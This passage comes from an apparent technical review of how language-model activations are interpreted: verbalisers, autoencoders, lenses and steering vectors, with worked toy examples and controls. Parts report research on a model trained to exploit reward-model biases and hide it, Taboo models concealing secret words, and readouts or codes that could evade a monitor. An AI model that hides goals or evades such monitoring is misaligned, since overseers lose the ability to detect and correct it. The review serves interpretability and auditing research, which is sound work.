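Oracles need questions with known answers for their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector $R(z)$. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that allow a close reconstruction:

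$$r = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

This reward doesn't require $z$ to be readable, so both models start with ordinary finetuning on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a passage. By the end of training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The verbaliser gets no question, so it has no hint about which answer the researcher expects. But quoting the input can also help the reconstructor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the explanations sometimes do this. They also acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things beyond what the activation encodes.

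Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that these verbalisers read more than the text, in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They finetuned three copies of each of four models to play Taboo, one copy for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then gave the three copies of each model identical prompts containing none of these words, and applied verbalisers trained only on the original models. The explanations named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

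The text and the verbaliser were the same for all three copies, so the difference must come from the activations. Li and colleagues had suggested looking for cases like this, where two models would respond differently to the same input.

This result is consistent with the zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy. The verbaliser has already learned the word "moon", and a model trained to hint at it probably keeps the concept active while answering. In contrast, the verbaliser has not learned Gravos Brixuna's taste in sport, which is also irrelevant to the prompt. A verbaliser seems able to identify a familiar concept that is active in the inspected model, but this is a much narrower ability than reporting whatever the model has learned.

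### Trusting a particular sentence

Even when a verbaliser reads the activation, individual claims in its explanation may be false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that training only checks whether the activation can be reconstructed from the text, not whether the text rules out a false alternative. Denamganaï tested this by using the reconstructor as a judge. It ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the true version higher in only 60% of 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

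More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, on three families of open models, explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which false wording carries the information the reconstructor needs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports such codes in an artificial setting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their own autoencoders, where paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely hurt the reconstruction.

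Repeated sampling helps somewhat. In a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94%, but left only 19% of the cases. Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't work, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026). Checking for agreement also won't reveal an error that the verbaliser makes every time. For example, a verbaliser that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz will probably do so in all ten samples.

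### A finetuned model as its own verbaliser

When a finetuned model is used as its own verbaliser, the inspected model and the verbaliser have learned the same new facts, as in the middle row of the table above, so the readout can't show which of the two an answer came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this situation when they audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases and conceal this. The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the study, but both of its halves started as copies of the audited model. The autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even for generic prompts.

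Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the training drew out what the audited model knew. An auditor may not care whether the study came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights, because those weights derive from the audited model. But the source matters for a claim that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

Training a verbaliser on a finetuned model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found this with Taboo models in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. For models trained only on the game and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on Taboo models with other secret words and 35% for those trained on models with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so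 they received the information but failed to report it. If the secret word is "leaf", perhaps the oracle learns to ignore it because it is present in every training activation and so never helps to tell one answer from another. For models trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

If the researcher who found "cake" in a finetuned model uses that model as the verbaliser, she should also give it activations from the base model. If "cake" still appears, the word probably comes from the verbaliser.

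She could also use the base model, or a verbaliser trained on it, to read the finetuned model's activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders work almost as well on lightly finetuned copies of a model, except for the largest of the four models they tested. The base model can name the word "cake", but it would be much worse at describing the false facts about baking, which only the finetuned model has learned.

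## What does it show when steering promotes a token?

The researcher with the "cake" vector can test it without a verbaliser by adding it to the activations of a running model and seeing whether the model starts writing about cake. If it does, this is sometimes the same evidence as a word in a list, in another form, though it looks much stronger because the vector has changed what the model does.

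### Direct and indirect promotion

Steering replaces an activation $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the resulting logits as

$$W_U\,\text{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. The vector $\alpha v$ itself stays in the residual stream until the end. Leaving normalisation aside, steering changes the logits by

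$$\alpha W_U v + W_U\big(R(\alpha) - R(0)\big)$$

The first term, the direct part, equals $\alpha$ times the logit-lens reading of $v$, so anyone who has decoded $v$ already knows it. The second term, the indirect part, comes from the later layers' response to the change, and only this part can reveal something that the logit lens didn't.

In the three-word model whose later layers swap the first and third coordinates, steering with $v = (1, 0, 0)$ at $\alpha = 1$ has these effects:

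| | cat | dog | bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct part | +2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Indirect part | −2 | −1.5 | +2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The logit lens reads this vector as "cat", but steering with it raises the probability of "bond" from 29% to 75%. The later layers cancel the direct promotion of "cat" completely.

### Strength

In a real model, the indirect part can't keep growing with $\alpha$. Each later layer normalises its input, which limits the size of its update, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that strong enough steering at every position brings the logits close to $W_U\,\text{LN}(v)$, the logit-lens reading of $v$, whatever the prompt.

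Suppose the swap in the toy model stops growing at $\alpha = 3$. At $\alpha = 10$, steering would then change the final activation by

$$10\,(1,0,0) + 3\,(-1,0,1) = (7,0,3)$$

which adds 14 to the logit of "cat" and only 6 to that of "bond". The same vector promotes "bond" at low strengths and "cat" at high ones.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also list the most likely next tokens when they steer models at a strength of 200. The vector for joy gives "happiness" and "laughter", and the one for mathematics gives "algebra" and "Pythagorean". If 200 is close to the limit, the logit lens would give about the same lists with less computation, so the steering results add little evidence about what the vectors mean.

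Raising a token's logit doesn't always raise its probability, either. If one adds $\alpha\,(1, 0, 0)$ to the toy activation just before the output step, the logit of "dog" keeps rising as $\alpha$ grows. Its probability rises from 23% to 27% at $\alpha = 1$, then falls to 21% at $\alpha = 2$ and 6% at $\alpha = 5$, because the logit of "cat" rises faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked token probabilities in eleven language models and found that most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. A researcher who tries only one strength could therefore mistake a vector that promotes a word for one that suppresses it.

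### Vectors that already contain the word

The usual way to build a steering vector is to take the average activation over prompts that involve a concept and subtract the average over prompts that don't. At the last layer, it is easy to work out what this vector promotes. The logits there equal the log probabilities of the next token, apart from a constant for each prompt. If one builds $v$ from normalised final activations, its effect on the logit of token $z$ is therefore

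$$(W_U v)_z = \overline{\log p_+(z)} - \overline{\log p_-(z)} + c$$

where the bars mark averages over prompts with and without the concept, and $c$ is the same for every token. If "cake" typically has a probability of 2% after the first set of prompts and 0.01% after the second, adding $v$ makes "cake" 200 times likelier relative to a token that is equally likely after both.

This promotion is trivial because the model was already predicting "cake" in the prompts used to make the vector, since a text that mentions cake is likely to mention it again. The extreme case is to use the "cake" row of $W_U$ as the steering vector. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that adding a token's row to the last layer's activation makes that token more likely, but this doesn't show that the model has learned anything about cake.

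The log-probability formula explains less at a model's intermediate layers. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered there, the tokens that dominated at high strength generally weren't those with the most extreme differences in log probability.

Early layers have a similar problem, because the residual stream there still consists largely of the input token's vector. Averaging over many occurrences of "cake" may therefore give something close to the input vector for "cake". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared steering vectors with the models' input vectors and found high similarity in the early layers of a Llama model, but not in a Qwen model. Adding such a vector is rather like adding the word to the prompt. The later layers may then produce text about cake. This promotion is indirect, but it shows little more than that the model responds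 to words in its prompt.

Prompts also differ in ways that nobody intended. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for ten concepts from examples with a natural mix of topics, and again from sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed sets, a standard averaging method produced vectors that pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction). The vectors' steering score, which combines the text's fluency and relevance with how well it expresses the concept, fell by 46%. If the researcher's cake prompts were all recipes, her vector might promote "oven" even if the model doesn't connect cake and ovens in any interesting way.

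### Predicting where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can predict which layers and concepts can be steered. Each prompt had a single-token answer, such as "Thursday" for "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Billa first measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. To build a steering vector for an answer such as "November", Billa then took the average activation for prompts with that answer and subtracted the average for prompts with any other answer. Adding this vector to the activations for those other prompts should raise the probability of "November".

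Steering worked better at layers where the lens was more accurate, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 depending on the model and task. Both rise with depth, which alone could produce a correlation. In Gemma-2-2B, the main model, the correlation after controlling for depth was 0.51 across all five kinds of task, and it remained clearly positive within four of the five.

Billa compared 24 concept pairs, such as solid/liquid. Across five models, the lens's best accuracy for a pair correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects and steering never affects. Without those, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

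One demonstration used a vector to steer Gemma-2-2B towards Paris on prompts about London. When the vector was applied at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The vector had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default.

The arithmetic of the direct part explains much of this. If the lens reads "November" from one group of activations and other months from the rest, the difference between their averages will usually promote "November" directly. The test measures the probability of the next token, where direct promotion matters most. The tuned lens predicted the best layer less well than the plain logit lens, which makes sense if the effect was mostly direct.

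The exception for odd and even numbers fits this explanation too. The lens was about 27% accurate, but steering moved the probability by less than one percentage point. When Billa decoded the steering vector, the target word "odd" ranked below 13,000th. The lens could decode the right answer from some activations, but the difference between the averages didn't point towards it.

Billa also trained ordinary probes, which separated the groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the early layers where steering had no effect.

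### A reasoning vector that mostly adds "To"

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of building them from prompts. The training rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Each run trained one vector at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged.

A vector added after the last layer affects the next token only directly, because no later layers process it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Training the whole model raised the score to 43.8%, so the vector alone achieved about half of that gain.

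This vector's top token under the logit lens was "To", and its largest effect was to make answers start with that word. Sinii and colleagues got about three quarters of the vector's gain by adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead of steering the model, so it probably shouldn't be called a reasoning vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped much less, raising the score from 11.7% to 14.7%.

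Directly promoting a token can therefore have large consequences, because the model's output becomes part of its input. An answer that starts with "To" apparently tends to go better than one that starts some other way. So a big change in behaviour doesn't imply that the vector did anything complicated inside the model.

Sinii and colleagues then trained a vector one layer earlier, so that the final layer could still process it, and Qwen's score rose to 36.9%. To isolate the vector's direct effect on the output, they added the same vector after the final layer, and the benefit fell to roughly that of the last-layer vector. The rest of the gain had come from the final layer's processing, mostly in its feed-forward network. When the vector was added before that network, the model also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep it from ending its answer too soon.

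Vectors in earlier layers worked in yet another way. By the end of the network, their effects on the activation had average cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only around 0.21 with the effect of the last-layer vector. As the change made by an early vector passed through the network, it also became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, so the early vectors don't work by simply reproducing the later ones.

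### Readable and unreadable vectors from finetuning

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B on data that never stated the underlying lesson. In one task, the model learned to choose the safer of two options, though neither was labelled safe or risky. In another, it learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, which was enough to work out that the city was Tokyo. They then tested whether the model could describe itself as cautious or name the city.

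The finetuning changed only a small add-on to one layer. For a given task, it contributed vectors along nearly the same line regardless of the text, so it acted much like a steering vector. Wang and colleagues averaged these vectors and decoded the result.

For the safety task, the top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious", "cautions" and words for reduction in several other languages, but also "clarinet". The risk vectors were often readable too. The Tokyo vector gave "teger", "URI" and "engender", but nothing about Japan. The vectors for the remaining tasks didn't appear readable either.

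The add-ons and steering vectors still gave the model some ability to identify Tokyo, so the vectors carried information even though the token list was unreadable. Depth may partly explain why the list was unreadable. The safety vector came from layer 22 and the Tokyo vector from layer 15. For a task about the function $3x + 2$, the best layer was layer 2, which is too early to expect much from the logit lens.

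Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors for these tasks directly. For an anonymous city, the obvious candidate is the activation at the city's real name minus the activation at its codename. Adding this vector in early layers worked well, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it, and training again from a different random start produced yet another vector. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but other directions may do so too, and the model need not store the concept along the one the researcher found.

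The strangest case was a vector that made the model choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. The vector was the same every time, so no single list of promoted tokens could describe its effect. It seems to work by changing what the last position attends to. Restoring the original attention queries, which determine this, removed the effect.

### Backtracking without "wait"

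Models trained to reason at length often stop partway and reconsider, typically with a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a finetuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

They had the reasoning model write solutions to problems and then ran the base model on the same texts. They took the base model's layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking and subtracted the average activation. These positions usually fall at the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector doesn't come from the word "Wait" itself.

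Under the logit lens, the vector didn't noticeably promote tokens containing "wait" or "but", whichever model's unembedding matrix was used. Adding the vector to the reasoning model still made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model didn't cause backtracking at any strength tested.

The direct part is small for these words in both models, so it can't explain this. The finetuned layers must respond to the vector in a way that the base model's layers don't. Vectors from later layers did decode to backtracking words, but they were less effective for steering.

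This conflicts with Billa's conclusion that a steering vector, when decoded, must give the target token a high weight. That rule seems to hold for late layers and one-word answers. Backtracking is a pattern over a long text, so a vector has many more chances to affect it through later layers and positions.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one reasoning model. They also found the direction throughout the model's text, including where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked where the direction was absent. Steering shows that this direction can make the reasoning model backtrack, but it is at best one of several causes, and we still mostly don't know what normally triggers backtracking.

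### Results from other models

Steering results often fail to carry over from one model to another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, uses the logit lens to change the output without adding a vector. It favours tokens whose probability has risen most since an earlier layer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B's accuracy and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%.

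DoLa's designers had tested it only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to start rising at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to distinguish them. The other two methods insert vectors made from worked examples of a task, and their success also varied widely between models.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same vectors. When Sinii and colleagues moved a full set of vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, the vectors gave 94% of the benefit of the vectors trained on that version. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse with vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B than with no vectors.

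### Controls

A steering experiment should include other vectors of the same length for comparison. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise also made their model write "Wait" more often, for reasons they don't know. Their backtracking vector had a much larger effect, but without this comparison they would have attributed the whole increase to it. Billa found that the disturbance to unrelated prompts correlated at 0.96 with the steering vector's length, so a comparison with shorter vectors would be nearly useless.

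Random vectors are a fairly weak baseline, because they needn't resemble anything the model normally produces. Vectors for other concepts make a harder test. Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with vectors from passages where the model was setting up a problem or making deductions, and the backtracking vector beat those too.

Length also matters when comparing parts of the same vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits concept vectors into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only 6–7% of the variance, so the experimenters rescaled both parts to the same size. Swapping one concept for another using the J-lens part then brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% using the remainder.

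The researcher should test several strengths, because a vector can promote different words at different strengths, and should also check how much steering damages the model's predictions on ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, for small $\alpha$ in their simplified model, the average damage grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$, while the direct push on a logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Halving the strength therefore halves the push but reduces the damage to a quarter. They measured the same U-shaped damage curve near zero in real models. If "cake" appears only at strengths where the model gives the same output for every prompt, the experiment has only reproduced the logit lens result.

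The third control **removes the direct part** by adding $\alpha v$ at the chosen layer, letting the later layers respond, and subtracting $\alpha v$ just before the final normalisation. In the toy model with the swap, this leaves the indirect row of the table, so "bond" still rises by 2. The opposite experiment adds $\alpha v$ only at the end, as Sinii and colleagues did, and measures the direct part alone.

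Removing the target token's row of $W_U$ from $v$ before steering can destroy the effect one wants to study. In the toy model, $v$ lies entirely along the "cat" row, so removing that row leaves nothing to promote "bond" either.

None of this addresses an early-layer vector that resembles the input vector for "cake", because such a vector promotes the token indirectly. The researcher can test such a vector with prompts that suggest cake without naming it. She can also write "cake" into the prompt and check whether the vector has any further effect.

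### What the researcher can claim

If the vector promotes "cake" only through the direct part, steering provides no evidence beyond the original readout. Whether the concept is *decodable* still depends on how often "cake" comes up for other vectors.

An indirect effect that survives the controls is more informative, because it shows that the later layers can turn this vector into text about cake. That supports part of the claim that the model uses the concept. But she added the vector herself, possibly at a strength that never occurs naturally. To show that the model uses it when continuing a weather report, she still needs the removal test.

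To claim that the model *represents* cake, we need to see effects that make sense across many situations. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the kind of effect to look for with an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while it read this message. The model said "lightning" when it reported what it had detected, but not earlier in its answer. A constant push towards the word would not explain this timing well.

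Similarly, steering with a good cake vector should add eggs and flour to a shopping list but leave a letter about tax unchanged. The safety vector in the study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this standard than most, because it came from training on choices and also affected how the model described itself. Even in that case, finding one effective direction doesn't show that the representation is confined to that direction.

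Steering can't establish that the *training text* was about cake. For example, the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained promotes "To" because answers that began with that word earned more reward. The model had no example answers to imitate during this training.

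## What can a model use without it appearing in a readout?

If the researcher decodes her activation difference and "cake" is nowhere near the top of the list, the finetuning may still have involved cake. The concept could be missing from the vector, or the method could be unable to read it, and she can't tell which from the list. For example, the backtracking vector made a model write "wait" without decoding to "wait", and the Tokyo vector helped a model identify the city even though its top tokens were fragments like "teger".

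A different lens can sometimes reveal a word that the logit lens misses. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model had to keep a concept in mind without naming it. It wrote about "a boot connecting with a sphere" and avoided the word "ball". At one position in a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. For the same activation, the logit lens gave punctuation, with probabilities of around 0.001. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that a variant called the R-lens, which replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from a different attribution method, reveals some intermediate concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens does.

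A trained verbaliser can also leave out a concept because of how it was trained. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on Taboo models, then switched off the finetuned weights in the oracles' layers 18 to 23. This raised the probability of the secret word in all five oracles they tested, and nearly tripled it in two, so the oracles' training had kept the word out of the answer.

### Using a property without naming it

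*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment with paired questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first reads a question that asks for either the next word of a passage or that word's part of speech. It then reads the short passage, which breaks off where the grammar requires an adjective.

When asked for the next word, the model answers "unacceptable", an adjective, but "adjective" doesn't appear among the J-lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, the model answers "adjective", and related tokens appear at three positions. The passage is the same both times, so only the question can explain the difference.

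Verb tense works the same way. The model correctly continues a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the readout, but "past" does appear if the question is about when the events happened. Gurnee and colleagues give dialect, register, grammatical number and tone as further examples. For instance, the model continues a passage in British spelling with "colour", while the name of the dialect appears at few or no positions.

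The model may not need the category "adjective" to find "unacceptable" likely, just as people speak grammatically without knowing any grammar. For tense, there is some further evidence. The experimenters built a probe from the difference between average activations on sentences with and without the property, then removed the part that J-lens directions could express. On real past-tense sentences, the probe's reading rose by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Telling the model to *imagine* that a sentence was in the past tense typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but left the probe's reading about the same. So tense can be decoded from a part of the activation that the J-lens doesn't read, although this doesn't show whether the model uses that part to choose verbs.

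A test on line breaks comes closer to showing that a model uses information missing from the readout, because it includes an intervention. The model continues a passage whose lines all have about the same width, so it needs some estimate of the current line's length. It breaks the line in roughly the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-lens readout. The experimenters then replaced the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, at every position, and the line break didn't move.

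When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers now appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The same replacement changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages. A researcher who read the activations only while the model was writing would have missed a quantity that the model uses and can report when asked.

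### Splitting a concept's vector

How much of a concept lies outside the J-lens directions? To get a vector $v$ for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split it:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{16} c_i d_i + r, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

The $d_i$ are the J-lens directions of sixteen tokens, chosen to fit $v$ closely, and $r$ is the remainder. The sum, called the readable part here, typically accounts for only 6–7% of the variance of $v$.

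To compare the readable part of a vector with the remainder, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was going to say "soccer", they replaced either the readable part or the remainder of the soccer vector with the same part of the rugby vector, then checked whether "rugby" reached the top five outputs.

They also tested two-step questions, where the model has to work out an unstated concept, such as China, before it can answer. For these questions, the vectors came from probes, whose readable part held 10–15% of the variance, and a swap counted as a success if the model's top answer changed to match the new concept.

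| Vector used for the swap | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The figures for naming an item are a little circular, since J-lens directions are constructed to make the model output particular words. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the model never outputs the swapped concept.

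The bottom row shows a test of whether later layers turn the remainder into something readable, which then changes the answer. To block this, the experimenters held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared. So a vector with nothing readable in it can become readable a few layers later, which is why it helps to look at more than one layer.

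The experimenters rescaled the two parts to the same length. The readable part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so they stretched it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The experiment shows that the readable part is far more effective for its length, but the gap between their effects is probably smaller at natural lengths.

In a forum post, Viswanath reports a similar split using an additional reader, a natural language autoencoder. When the injected vector was the unreadable part of a concept, the model's responses denied that anything had been injected and never named the concept, but the autoencoder's output named it nearly every time. The injection also affected the model's output, raising the log probability of the concept's token by 21. The test is informal, but it shows that a concept can be absent from one readout, and even from the model's own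 report, yet appear in another.

The remaining 93% or so of the variance needn't be 93% of the information, and nobody has a full account of what it does. But the model can do a lot without the readable part. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected, though accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the harshest version. They also found that at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features lined up well with a few J-lens directions, leaving aside features that just predict the next token. The rest included a feature for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and it is hard to imagine which single word a lens should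 give for either.

### Concepts without a token of their own

Other concepts have a name, but it takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives Llama-3.1-8B a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should reach it through "black hole". The J-lens can show only "black", which ranks eighth at layer 24 and could also be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't properly solve this, because "hole black" has the same average.

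The paper's method, Concept Lens, first generates candidates. It takes tokens from the J-lens list as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in view. To get a vector for a phrase $C$, it tells the model to remember the phrase and then has it read "The capital of France is Paris." It averages the activations over this unrelated sentence, after subtracting what is normally there, and adjusts the result to the layer under inspection. The score for the resulting vector $v_C$ is, up to a constant,

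$$\frac{N(J v_C)}{\lVert N(J v_C)\rVert}\cdot N(J h)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $J$ is the J-lens matrix for that layer and $N$ is the final normalisation. The score is high if the phrase and the activation push the output in the same direction.

The experimenters tested this on five models with 2,400 prompts, each of which involved an unstated concept several tokens long. On average, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts, or 54.5% when built on the R-lens. The template lens, an earlier method that needs a fixed list of phrases and a prepared vector for each, did so for 21.7%.

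Adding the right phrase to the candidates by hand put it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. With the complete method, the figure was only 23.1% to 61.9%. So in most failures, the activation would have matched the phrase well, but the phrase was not among the candidates. An ordinary lens likewise cannot show any phrase outside its vocabulary.

A model may also use numbers without their appearing in a readout. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's answers about countries in 42 of 48 trials by swapping J-lens directions, but the same method failed in all 48 trials with number words. They leave open whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-lens directions or has its own directions for numbers that don't match those of the number tokens.

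Relations are even harder to read out. We can't tell who bit whom from a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite", even if the model represents that information.

### Information in attention patterns

Every lens so far reads one vector at a time, but attention depends on pairs of positions. How much an attention head at position $t$ takes from an earlier position $s$ depends on

$$\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

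where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the normalised activations, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices belonging to that head, and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. A softmax over all available positions turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a text mentions Anna and Ben, and the model has to repeat one of the names. It may choose through one attention head that gives 90% of its weight to the "Anna" position. Before that head runs, "Anna" needn't be readable at the last position. The vector there only has to contain something that matches the "Anna" position after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are applied, and $W_U$ may decode that as nonsense. After the head runs, "Anna" is readable, but the reason the model chose it may still not be. GPT-2's late copying of "plasma" may be an example.

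Gurnee and colleagues point out that a concept missing at the last position may also be available at an earlier one, because attention can retrieve anything an earlier layer computed there.

In principle, the J-lens includes the effect of an activation on later attention weights. But what a head copies when its weights change depends on the prompt, so much of this effect should cancel out when the lens is averaged over prompts. When the experimenters held the attention weights fixed, the lens found intermediate concepts about as well as the standard version, and its directions sometimes had stronger effects on the output. The standard J-lens therefore doesn't seem to gain much from including changes in attention weights.

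### Features that act through later layers

A feature from a sparse autoencoder has one vector that detects it in an activation and another, $v$, that stands for what it contributes to the residual stream. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the effect of a small increase in the feature on the logits as

$$W_U\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J^k)\Big]v$$

Here $J^k$ describes how the update from a later attention or feed-forward step responds to a small change. With two later steps, the product is

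$$(I+J^2)(I+J^1) = I + J^1 + J^2 + J^2J^1$$

The $I$ is again the direct path that the logit lens reads, and the other terms are routes through one or both of the later steps. A feature that acts only through these routes gives an empty or meaningless list under the logit lens, however large its effect. Query Lens keeps all the terms and calculates them for a particular input, whereas the J-lens averages over many inputs.

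To test the lists, Lee and colleagues steered models with individual features after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking, and counted how many were in each method's own top 25:

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

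Query Lens is better on every model, and its relative advantage grows in earlier layers, where more computation follows. But even at its best, it misses about 85% of the tokens that a feature promotes most. Part of the reason must be that steering makes large changes while the formula describes small ones. A token's absence from one of these lists is very weak evidence that the feature doesn't promote it.

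A feature may also respond to cake without promoting any words for it. A second version of Query Lens looks for such inputs by working backwards from the detecting vector to the input tokens that would activate the feature most. In GPT-2 Small, its lists covered 39.3% of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature in real text, compared with 11.7% for the better of two logit-lens versions.

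### Counts that don't reach the answer

Information can also be decodable in the middle of a model and missing by the end. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than guessing.

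Linear probes on the activations recovered the right count much more often than the model answered correctly. At the last token of the word, they were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for words that weren't in their training data. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The probes could decode the count whether or not the model went on to get it right.

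Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to wrong answers and tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", steps in the last two layers widened the gap by about 21 percentage points. In LLaMA3.2-3B, which answers almost at random, the last feed-forward network widened it by about 7.5 points.

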